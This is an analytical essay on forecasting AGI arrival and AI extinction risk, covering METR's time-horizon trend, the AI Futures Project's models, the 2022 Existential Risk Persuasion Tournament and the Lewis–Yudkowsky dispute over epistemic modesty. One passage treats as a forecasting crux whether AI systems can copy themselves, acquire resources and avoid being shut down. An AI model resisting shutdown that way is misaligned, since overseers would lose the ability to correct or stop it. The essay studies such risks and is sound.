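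On 20 November 2026, METR released a new version of its task suite, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In the full title of their post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities kept improving exponentially while models remained weaker at work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Someone who extends the line for checkable tasks to all of AI research assumes that models' ability to do work that needs judgement will follow the same trend.

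### A forecast that names its methods

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) shows how a forecast can do without the disputed terms. The post goes through the ways of predicting AGI one by one, describing each and reporting its result. Kokotajlo calls the group's own model "gearsy" and adds that some people might call it "inside-viewy", a term he dislikes.

The group's model starts from METR's trend and adds growth in computing power and staff, and the speed-up AI gives to AI research. The other methods are an expert survey, combined forecasts from the websites Metaculus and Manifold, the growth of AI companies' revenue, and estimates of computation based on the brain, including Cotra's biological anchors. The methods forecast different events.

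| Method | Answer in December 2025 | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey of AI academics | 2047 | Machines outperform people at every possible task without help |
| The same survey | 2116 | Machines can fully automate every occupation |
| Metaculus and Manifold | 2030 | AGI, which the post doesn't define here |
| Revenue extrapolation | End of 2031 | AI revenue reaches $100 trillion a year, most of the world economy |
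| Brain-based computation (Cotra) | 2050 | AI has at least the impact of the industrial revolution |
| METR's trend, in the group's model (Kokotajlo's settings) | Late 2029 | AI can replace an AI company's whole coding staff |
| METR's trend, in the group's model (Eli Lifland's settings) | Late 2031 | AI matches a company whose coders are all as good as its best one, 30 times as fast and 30 times as many |

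Averaging the middle column would not make sense, because an AI that replaces programmers might arrive years before one that can do every job, and the survey's two answers are 69 years apart.

The group also separates its model from its all-things-considered view. Lifland's all-things-considered median is about a year and a half later than his model's, mostly to allow for mistakes he hadn't found. Kokotajlo kept his model's median but widened the range. He wrote that his intuition pointed to an earlier date, but that he was mostly trusting the model over it. Readers can reject any of these steps and still accept the others.

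Naming a method doesn't make it reliable. The group's previous model, from April 2025, also extended METR's trend, but its forecast for a superhuman coder was three to five years earlier than the December model's. New data accounted for little of the change. The April model had ignored the growing difficulty of finding new improvements, and a programming error had exaggerated how much early AI systems would speed up research.

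### Extending revenue

The revenue method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025 and growing about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion in six years, at the end of 2031.

The group itself raised the main objection, that every earlier fast-growing technology sector has levelled off. This is a reference class argument, and the group answered it with a causal one, that AI could be the exception because it can in principle do any work. In the terms of Hanson's 2008 post, that answer might count as an excuse, but the group stated both the class and its reason for leaving it, so readers can judge the reason. It also admitted that nobody knows what level of revenue would amount to AGI.

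The projected date is very sensitive to the growth rate. The line reaches $100 trillion in late 2033 if revenue triples every year, and in 2038 if it doubles. Kokotajlo said in advance that growth of four times or more in 2026 would point to an earlier AGI, and growth of two times or less to a later one. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had alone reached an annual revenue rate of more than $2.5 billion. By August the group had gone from using revenue as a rough check to considering it as one of two new ways to set the level of computation at which their model predicts full coding automation. They preferred the other, which was the amount by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

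### The updates of 2026

The April post moved Kokotajlo's median for an AI that can replace a company's coders from late 2029 to mid-2028. Its reasons include METR's new table, three newly tested models and the faster doubling time. Kokotajlo had also cut the time horizon he thinks such an AI needs, measured at 80 percent success, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That last change is a judgement about where on the trend line such an AI would appear, which can't be derived by fitting METR's data.

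Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses". It is unclear what time horizon corresponds to full coding automation, or whether any finite horizon does, and people disagree strongly about how far the trend should bend upward.

The group has also graded its own predictions. AI 2027, a scenario it published in April 2025, depicts AI automating its own development during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. With data up to July 2026, they raised this estimate to about 75 percent. Few other forecasters in these disputes have a record like this, though one scenario checked over little more than a year is a small test.

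Their largest revision came in November, and a trend was only part of the reason. METR had spent time inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI accounted for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4 percent under even their most aggressive model. They now expected an AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Their simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, depending on which series they extended.

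The group says METR's report changed its mind more than any other single source. Outsiders can't check the most important parts of that report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. So the November forecast extends trends from a starting point that readers must accept on METR's word. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of such an AI in 2027 at under 50 percent. He also asked why people had needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about themselves for months.

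## Deferring to experts and forecasters on AI risk

Readers who changed their predicted date for AGI because of METR's report on Anthropic were deferring to METR. Deference matters even more when the question is whether AI will kill everyone. Few people have a model of how that would happen, and there are no past cases to count, so people look up what experts or good forecasters think. They often quote a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 and surveys of AI researchers.

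A reader who adopts a forecaster's probability is deferring to the forecaster, whether the forecaster got it from a reference class, a causal argument or a hunch. The superforecasters' median came partly from arguments about how hard it would be for an AI to kill people who live in remote places, though someone who quotes it, as the blogger Bentham's Bulldog later did, may suppose that it came only from base rates.

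### The tournament

The institute, whose researchers include Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 superforecasters, who had proved accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 89 experts. The experts included well-published AI researchers, graduate students in synthetic biology, and think-tank staff who study threats to humanity in general. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams of experts and superforecasters, and finally reviewed other teams' forecasts.

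Forecasts made in 2022 about 2100 can't be checked in time to pay the forecasters for accuracy. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would forecast, and scored better the closer their predictions were. The organisers also gave prizes for persuasive written reasons.

The people with the best reciprocal scores gave lower risk estimates than the rest. The institute suggested giving their forecasts more weight if people who are good at predicting opinions are also good at predicting events, but nobody knows whether that holds over such long periods. The superforecasters had better scores because they were better at predicting one another's forecasts, and they are a small social group who have spent years discussing forecasts together. Superforecasters and experts were about equally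 good at predicting the experts' forecasts.

These are the median forecasts for 2100:

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.38% | 3% |

The organisers had hoped that the groups would persuade each other. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and with money on offer for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. They note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run,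 and overestimated how worried everyone else was. This pattern fits their explanation, but it would also appear if the worried participants had good reasons and wrongly assumed that others had seen them.

The experts were an unusual sample. About 42 percent had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and half of the experts dropped out before the end. The 3 percent figure therefore comes from AI experts who were willing to spend months debating existential risk, and other AI experts may be less worried.

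### What the forecasters were doing

Some of the teams' written reasons used reference classes. Participants with low forecasts pointed out that bold predictions of AGI, such as those of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, had failed before, and that AI experts had a record of excessive optimism. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who thought people were underrating AI, reported that many of his colleagues saw recent progress as the kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He found this understandable, because someone who follows AI through the headlines sees 75 years of overstatement, with success always predicted to be about 30 years away. McCluskey thought the pattern had recently reversed, but he couldn't get his colleagues to look closely enough to see why he thought so.

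Other reasons were about causes. Some teams argued that killing all but 5,000 people would be enormously difficult because millions live in remote places where they pose no threat to an AI. Some also argued that armies would fight back and that governments wouldn't give an AI sole control of nuclear weapons. Each of these claims is an inside view in the original sense, whether or not it is right.

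Doubts about when AGI would arrive partly explain the low median. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and the experts' rose from 2 percent to 6 percent, though only about two dozen experts answered. The experts' figure was still six times as high as the superforecasters', so the groups also disagreed about what AGI would do.

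Deference works best when the people you defer to have judged independently, and these participants had not entirely done so. The organisers had given them a list of seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of which were 5 percent. One participant thought that about an eighth of his group had copied the structure of a forecast by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and filled in their own numbers. Another, who put the risk of extinction at 22 percent, suspected that people treated the published estimates of 5 or 10 percent as the extreme position and didn't want to exceed them. These are two people's impressions, but they are a reason not to treat the tournament as entirely separate from the estimates on that list when counting evidence.

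### Pairing worried people with sceptics

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, suspected that many participants had never heard the arguments that AI could cause human extinction, and that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) by giving fewer people more time.

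A study in April and May 2023 brought together 11 sceptics, who had put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament, and 11 concerned participants, whom the organisers expected to put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe above 10 percent. The study defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, some of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Over eight weeks the participants read, argued on a forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant spent 31.

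The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously. By the end, the groups could describe each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. The researchers chose both groups for their disagreement, so neither median is an estimate of what experts in general believe.

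The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. The best one for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers illustrated it with a typical pair called Blake and Yael.

| Chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) |
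|---|---|---|
| Before the answer is known | 0.2% | 22.9% |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

Finding the abilities would push Yael and Blake further apart. Finding nothing would bring them closer, but only because Yael would worry less. By the researchers' measure, learning the answer would be expected to remove about 5 percent of the disagreement. Many sceptics were more responsive than Blake. Their median would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent if the abilities were found, still far below the concerned group's figure.

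The groups agreed about more than one would expect from their medians. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people cognitively in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, to at least one severe outcome in the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in well-being. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median sceptic expected this in 2450, and the median concerned participant in 2045.

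The sceptics thought extraordinary change would be slow, but they didn't consider it improbable. Rosenberg and colleagues describe them as "somewhat anchored" on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and as doubtful of theoretical arguments with several steps. They wanted demonstrations of dangerous abilities. But they also made causal arguments, for example that AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that society would respond well to early warnings.

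Change is slow in most decades. But a forecaster who assumes it will be slow for the whole century also needs to know how often exceptions occur, and Hanson could find only two jumps in the growth of the human economy.

The concerned group also had a reference class, starting from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans reached new continents and many large mammals died out. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after learning more about that base rate. It would therefore be wrong to call the sceptics' forecast the outside view and the concerned group's forecast the inside view.

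Both groups were also deferring to people like themselves. For each group, one of the most informative questions was whether such people would change their minds. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk from 25 percent to 6 percent if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their own estimates by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would mostly take this as a sign that the researchers had learned something new, which is reasonable. But it also means that a reader who adopts the concerned group's median is partly deferring, indirectly, to the same few researchers.

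### How the forecasts about AI turned out

A reader who defers to either group usually does so because of its record. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability that each group had given to what AI systems went on to achieve:

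| Achievement | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters had expected the Olympiad gold in 2035 and the experts in 2030. Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. But the four results are close to a single piece of evidence, because the same improvement in language models drove them all. A group that underestimated that improvement would be wrong on all four. The Olympiad result also counts against the slower forecasters only because it came early. If no AI had reached gold by mid-2025, the question would still be open, and they would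 not yet have been proved right.

Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. One reason is that the experts also expected faster progress in climate technology, which advanced less than either group predicted. In 2024, machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Expecting faster change made the experts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, so their better results on AI don't show that they are better forecasters in general.

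The participants were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, so an ordinary reader has good reason to prefer their short-range forecasts to a guess. But individual participants did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat the trend rule, so a reader who extended the trend would have done about as well on these questions as one who deferred to the participants.

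### From the next election to 2100

The institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the settled questions and their beliefs about extinction. Readers therefore can't use the short-range record to choose between 0.38 percent and 3 percent. The two groups had agreed about many short-range AI questions from the start, so those questions were a poor test of which group was more accurate.

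The superforecasters earned their reputation on shorter-term questions. In one large comparison with other forecasters, the average question was open for 214 days. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a 2023 study of slow-moving political trends, by Tetlock and others, as the main evidence about longer periods. In that study, experts beat simple extrapolation from base rates on some types of question even over 25 years, though they were much less accurate than over two years. Nobody has measured how accurate such forecasts are over 75 years.

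Forecasts of rare events are also hard to score. If there is no extinction by 2100, the Brier score penalises a forecast of 3 percent by 0.0009 and a forecast of 0.38 percent by about 0.00001, a difference too small to show which forecaster was better. Telling them apart would take something like a hundred separate risks of the same kind. About three would happen if the experts were right, and probably none if the superforecasters were. Humanity can't run that test, and forecasts of extinction can be scored only if it doesn't happen.

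Tetlock has acknowledged the problem. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write that forecasting tournaments are "misaligned with the goal of producing actionable forecasts of existential risk", because feedback is slow and nearer events that can stand in for the distant ones are hard to find. The next questions from the 2022 tournament will be settled in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1 percent and the experts at 9 percent.

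### Surveys of AI researchers

A reader could defer instead to the people who build AI. The research group AI Impacts has run large surveys of them. In its 2022 survey, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Only 17 percent of those invited replied, which would distort the median if people worried about AI were more likely to answer. One critic thought they were, but he offered no data.

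A clearer problem is that the experts' answers depend on how the questions are worded. The AI Futures Project took two dates from the 2023 survey, 2047 for machines being better at every task and 2116 for their being able to do every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second date shouldn't be later than the first. A reader who defers to "the experts' date for AGI" therefore has to choose which question to use, and the two answers are 69 years apart.

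Estimates of risk may be just as unstable. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about human extinction, their median was 5 percent in one version of the question and 1 in 15 million in another, which asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events. An institute employee expected the participants in its tournament to be less easily swayed, since the experts already had views and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. That seems likely, but the institute hadn't tried both versions on them. Even if it's true, the AI researchers' 5 percent might still change if the question were asked in a different format.

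### What Tetlock's findings support

People on both sides of the debate over whom to trust about AI cite Tetlock's research. One essayist on the Effective Altruism Forum used it to argue against trusting the experts. He wrote that, according to Tetlock, specialists consistently overestimate risks from their own field, and that forecasts beyond about ten years are almost useless for policy. He added that the base rate of human extinction is zero, so any estimate of the danger from technology should start from zero.

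Tetlock found that forecasts become less accurate as the horizon lengthens, but the 25-year results make "almost useless" too strong a description of long-range forecasts. In the tournament, the experts estimated higher risks than the superforecasters, so at least one group is wrong, but the results don't show which. So far, experts have underestimated AI progress.

The starting point of zero doesn't come from Tetlock's method. No evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero, and even Laplace's rule gives an event that has never happened some chance of happening next. If long-range forecasts are useless, a forecast that humanity is almost certainly safe is useless too. One sceptic in the 2024 study was more consistent, since he cited Tetlock's view that such forecasts are very unreliable and didn't exempt his own.

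Another forum user defended the superforecasters by citing research in which they had outperformed intelligence analysts on geopolitics, although the analysts knew more about it. The user asked why the superforecasters were unconvinced when they had read the same surveys of AI experts as everyone else. A second user replied that geopolitics has clear reference classes and that most people pick up a passable understanding of it from the news, but that neither was true of AI in 2022. Later results favour this reply, since the superforecasters did worse than the experts on the AI questions that have been settled.

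The first user's better argument was that extinction by AI would involve some kind of struggle between AI systems and states, and that someone who builds language models has no special knowledge of war. This is a good reason to split the question, deferring to AI researchers about what the systems will be able to do and to other people about how governments and armies would respond. Splitting it is closer to the method in *Superforecasting* than adopting a single median. The medians for extinction aren't split this way, although the follow-up question about AGI by 2070 was a step towards it.

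A reader who wants to defer only to proven forecasters still has to choose among them. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that several forecasters who had done especially well in recent contests, including a group called Samotsvety, gave higher estimates of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that these forecasters mostly moved in the same circles. The choice still matters because people can pick forecasters who agree with them as easily as they can pick a convenient reference class.

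## The dispute over epistemic modesty

Before choosing which forecasters to defer to, a reader has to decide how much weight to give her own reasoning against other people's. People often argue about this using "inside view" to mean one's own opinion and "outside view" to mean everyone else's. Epistemic modesty is the position that people should give their own reasoning little or no more weight than the reasoning of others who are equally well placed to judge. In late 2017, Gregory Lewis, who worked on catastrophic biological risks, published a long defence of epistemic modesty, and Yudkowsky attacked the position in a book, *Inadequate Equilibria*.

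### Lewis's case for deferring

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis 2017) begins with a mother who plans to make easy money by betting that Google's share price will fall. Her child could reply that she would be betting against hedge funds with more data and better computers, that research shows day traders tend to make little, or that the whole family thinks it's a bad idea. Lewis introduces the first reply as an outside view and the second as a reference class, and he counts all three as modesty. Each reply puts the mother in a group of people and infers from the group how likely she is to be right, without using any facts about Google.

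He defends a strong version of the idea. He thinks that on almost any question, your belief should follow the balance of opinion among your epistemic peers (people as well placed to judge as you are) and superiors, with your own conviction counting for no more than one peer's.

His main argument is about symmetry. Adam and Beatrice are peers who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. They have told each other all their reasons, and Adam still puts the probability at 80 percent and Beatrice at 40. Oliver, who knows nothing about trees, should say 60, because he has no reason to favour either of them. Adam and Beatrice also know that they are peers, so they should say 60 too. If Adam went a little higher because he finds the shape of the leaves convincing, he would be counting the leaves twice, since they are already the reason he said 80.

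Lewis adds that averages get more accurate as more people contribute. When people guess how many sweets are in a jar, the average is usually closer than nearly all the individual guesses. If the errors are independent, the average of 100 guesses has a typical error one tenth the size of a single person's. But if people share some of the same mistakes, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.25, the typical error of an average of *n* guesses is √(0.25 + 0.75/*n*) times that of one guess. For 100 people that is about half, and a million people would do hardly any better.

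It can be hard to tell whether two opinions are independent. A few days after Lewis's essay, a blog post called *Epistemic modesty* (2017) made very similar points in favour of modesty. Its writer had found out about the essay only after finishing the post, but both writers had discussed the subject with the same person, Ben Pace.

Lewis thinks you should adopt the view of people who know far more than you do. He compares the amateur to a sundial and the expert to an atomic clock. Once you have read the clock, you learn nothing more about the time from the sundial. His rule of thumb is to find the people most likely to be expert on a question and believe them if they agree. If they disagree, you should have little confidence in any answer, even if months of study have led you to favour one camp.

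One argument for epistemic modesty is that anyone who dismisses the experts as biased has to explain how their own judgment is better. Economists may have political biases, but amateurs can have the same biases and know less economics. Someone who believes they have found evidence the experts missed can show it to them. If the experts barely change their minds, the evidence was probably weaker than it looked.

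### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky thinks it is all right to work out where particular institutions fail, to conclude, for example, that you could state a better monetary policy than the Bank of Japan's, and to change your mind if events contradict you. He doesn't claim that outsiders usually know better.

In *Blind Empiricism*, a chapter of the book, Yudkowsky (2017) describes three conversations with people who he thought had learned to distrust theories altogether. One was the founder of a company whose product Yudkowsky disguises as "Snowshoes". The founder said that, on the outside view, he shouldn't expect his company to grow larger than the average firm in a related industry. Yudkowsky asked how many of the snowshoes already in use would be worth replacing with the new kind, but the founder thought this was too much like optimism. Yudkowsky believed that a company couldn't even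 reach the average unless its founder had some idea of who would buy the product and why. He warns that his account is unfair to the people he spoke to.

Yudkowsky accepts the outside view for routine tasks like Christmas shopping. He cites a 2002 study by Buehler, Griffin and Ross in which people who described their shopping plans in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who gave no details expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. For less routine questions, he repeats the objection he had made to Hanson in 2008, that the cases being compared may not be alike enough.

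In the next chapter, which is about modesty itself, Yudkowsky observes that a modest person may trust causal models in general and only be reluctant to rely on their own rather than other people's.

Yudkowsky's main objection to modesty is that it wastes evidence. If you judge your reliability only by the track record of people who think they reason well, you will rate yourself poorly, because many of them are crackpots. But you also know what you have studied and practised, and probability theory requires using everything you know. Yudkowsky illustrates this with sleep. Dreamers often believe they are awake, so someone who considered only her belief that she is awake would have to assign a 33 percent chance to being asleep. An awake person has much more evidence than that, and she can use it even though a dreamer couldn't.

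This is a good argument against a rule that forbids people to consider anything specific about themselves, but Lewis lets people claim to be better judges if they can show it. He and Yudkowsky disagree about how often people can show it. Being awake feels different from dreaming for most people, but understanding economics may feel much the same as only thinking you understand it, so the feeling is poor evidence of competence.

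Yudkowsky also asked a defender of modesty why he didn't believe in God when most people do. "Just no," the man replied. Yudkowsky wanted to know why he couldn't also say "just no" to interpretations of quantum mechanics that he rejects. A person who decides when to make exceptions to modesty is still relying on their own judgement.

Lewis gives a fuller answer, putting the probability that God exists at 10 percent. He mostly discounts the worldwide majority who believe, because they don't form their beliefs independently. He also discounts philosophers of religion, most of whom are theists, because believers may be more likely to take up the subject. These are sensible reasons, but he had to judge for himself how much weight to give each group's opinion.

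Yudkowsky does defer to some people. He once disagreed with a colleague, Anna Salamon, about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs (money or effort already spent). He wanted to write a careful script, while she wanted to have some volunteers improvise a lesson and see what happened. He spent two months on the script, and it failed. Salamon had understood his reasons and still disagreed, so he concluded that he was no better than she was at judging which of two people is thinking more clearly. After that he hesitated to disagree with her. He points out that a rule of deferring to the majority or to the person with the bigger reputation wouldn't have helped, because there were only two of them and he was the better known.

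One reader objected that a modest person would have told both of them to ask an experienced teacher. Another asked who the experts on teaching rationality would be, and suggested school maths teachers, lecturers and psychologists. The principle of modesty doesn't determine which of these to choose.

### What philosophers say about disagreement

The formal starting point is a theorem in Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). It shows that if two people start from the same prior, revise their beliefs by the rules of probability, and have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities for an event, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. The result holds even if the two people have seen different evidence and never describe it to each other.

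Lewis quotes an example by Hal Finney in which two people reach agreement without averaging their estimates. Someone tosses two coins out of sight. You learn that the first is heads, and another person learns that the second is heads. You each report a 50 percent chance that both are heads. If either of you had learned of a tail, that person would have reported zero, so you can now both be certain that there are two heads. You then agree on 100 percent, although the average of your reports was 50. Aumann's theorem therefore doesn't support averaging estimates, because people agree by learning from each report something about what the other person has seen.

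The shared prior is the hardest condition to meet in arguments about AI. Someone who began by expecting AGI to take fifty years and someone who began by expecting a thousand can both reason perfectly from the same evidence and still disagree. In *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), Hanson and another economist, Tyler Cowen, were suspicious of such differences. They thought that people disagree largely because each assumes from the start that he reasons better than others. People disapprove of that assumption in others, so Cowen and Hanson concluded that typical disagreements are dishonest.

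In 2007, two philosophers argued for giving a peer's opinion the same weight as your own. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Adam Elga imagines that you and a friend judge horse races equally well but sometimes disagree about which horse won. If you could favour your own verdict each time just because it was yours, you could conclude after many races that you were the better judge, without anyone checking the results. Elga thought this absurd. In *Epistemology of Disagreement: The Good News*, David Christensen describes two friends who divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 per person and the other gets $45. Christensen argues that if they are equally good at arithmetic, each should become about as confident in the other's answer as in their own. Neither can simply insist that their own sum was right, because that sum is what they disagree about.

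Thomas Kelly replied that the equal weight view leaves out the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20 percent. Adam judges it correctly and says 20, while Beatrice misjudges it and says 80. Under equal weight both should move to 50, whichever of them read the evidence correctly. Kelly thinks that what they should believe depends on the evidence as well as on the two opinions, so Adam should move less than Beatrice. He accepts that opinions can outweigh the original evidence when many peers have reached them independently.

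Adam can't tell that he is the one who got it right, because Beatrice is just as confident. Kelly's view may correctly describe what each of them has reason to believe, but it gives them no way to find out which of them should change their mind. Lewis suspects that some of his critics are arguing that a person is entitled to keep their view, while he is arguing about what makes people more accurate.

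Another objection to modesty is that few philosophers accept a version as strong as Lewis's, so a modest person apparently ought to give it up. Lewis makes an exception for beliefs about modesty, which he admits is inelegant. The philosopher Daoust notes that many epistemologists think people must regard their own standards as among the most reliable available to them, since otherwise they should switch to better ones. Lewis can accept this because he believes deferring is the more reliable standard.

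### Choosing the advisers

Suppose three advisers put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38, 5 and 30 percent. You consider them equally good judges and want a compromise between their estimates. The plain average is (0.38 + 5 + 30)/3, or about 12 percent.

You could also average the odds. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), which gives 0.0038, 0.0526 and 0.4286. The geometric mean is the cube root of their product, about 0.044. Converting this back gives 0.044/1.044, or about 4 percent. Both methods give different answers if you drop one of the advisers:

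| Advisers | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 11.8% | 4.2% |
| Without the 0.38% adviser | 17.5% | 13.1% |
| Without the 5% adviser | 15.2% | 3.9% |
| Without the 30% adviser | 2.7% | 1.4% |

In Lewis's example of the oak, the two methods give 60 and 62 percent, so it hardly matters which one Adam and Beatrice use. Here one result is almost three times the other. Lewis says in a footnote that plain averaging isn't quite right, but he expects a more precise rule to give much the same result. When the probabilities are small and far apart, no rule can come close to both methods' results.

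The plain average makes sense if you think one adviser has the right probability but don't know which. With the geometric mean, it doesn't matter whether you average before or after updating on new evidence. If the evidence doubles every adviser's odds, it also doubles the combined odds, which isn't generally true of the plain average. Either method can be badly affected by an extreme opinion. If the most optimistic adviser had said 0.0038 percent, the plain average would still be about 12 percent, but the geometric mean would fall below 1 percent.

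The choice of advisers matters even more, since the figures in the table run from 1.4 to 17.5 percent. A modest person therefore has to choose peers, much as a forecaster has to choose a reference class. Someone already worried about AI will tend to think the third adviser understands the subject best. Elga noticed the same difficulty in disputes about abortion, where people on opposite sides disagree about so many related questions that neither may consider the other an equally good judge.

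Lewis gives an example where the answer would have depended on which experts you chose. In the early 1940s, someone might have asked whether explosives would soon become many orders of magnitude more powerful. Experts on explosives would generally have said no, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. To prefer the physicists, you had to see that the question was about physics. Lewis admits that such decisions look more and more like an inside view. He suggests checking whether one group changed its mind after talking to the other, or whether someone who had heard both sides, such as the American government, sided with one. A reader replied that an ordinary person at the time could hardly have learned any of this, because the work was secret.

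### Whose record is better

In the comments on *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Lewis reduced Yudkowsky's position to two claims, that experts do badly enough on a fair number of subjects for a careful outsider to do better, and that outsiders can reliably tell which subjects these are. Lewis thought the second claim needed a track record to support it. Yudkowsky partly anticipated this objection in another chapter, *Living in an inadequate world*, where he warns that sloppy reasoners will find a broken institution every time they look for one.

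Lewis credited Yudkowsky and the people around him with one big success, their early concern about AI, and little else. The argument about the Bank of Japan in Yudkowsky's book came from a recognised authority, and the book's other main example was a medical treatment tried on one person. Another commenter thought the same people had a really strong record, but was judging them on philosophical questions, such as free will and the interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which nobody can yet say who is right.

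Lewis compares people with a reputation for being right against the experts to venture capitalists, because their bold guesses come true more often than chance would predict but still fail more often than not. He therefore thinks that when such a person disputes a consensus, you should become less confident in the consensus without adopting their view. He bases this on his impression of these people and doesn't count any cases.

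Yudkowsky said that he would take modesty very seriously if he saw modest people outperform everyone else. A reader suggested that he enter a forecasting tournament, since a careful average of many forecasts beats nearly every individual forecaster. Another reader answered that this works well for short-term yes-or-no questions, because the organisers can see who has been accurate and give those people more weight. On more complicated questions, they would have to look at how people reason. Most of what people want to know about AI in 2100 is of this more complicated kind.

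### Two questions under one name

In *Blind Empiricism* Yudkowsky is mostly comparing statistics with causal reasoning. In the chapter after it he is comparing one's own judgement with other people's. These are separate questions, and a person can combine the answers in four ways:

| | Relying on your own judgement | Relying on someone else's |
|---|---|---|
| **Statistical** | Davidson estimates the chance of AGI from how often ambitious research succeeds | A reader who can't check Davidson's reference classes adopts his 8 percent |
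| **Causal** | Yudkowsky argues from how self-improvement would work that one AI could outrun its rivals | A reader who can't check that argument believes it because she trusts him |

People have called all of these the outside view except the third, Yudkowsky's own argument. Going by Kokotajlo's lists, they have also called the last one the inside view. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* wrote that if you work out that something belongs to a certain reference class, people will say you are taking the outside view, even though you haven't deferred to anybody.

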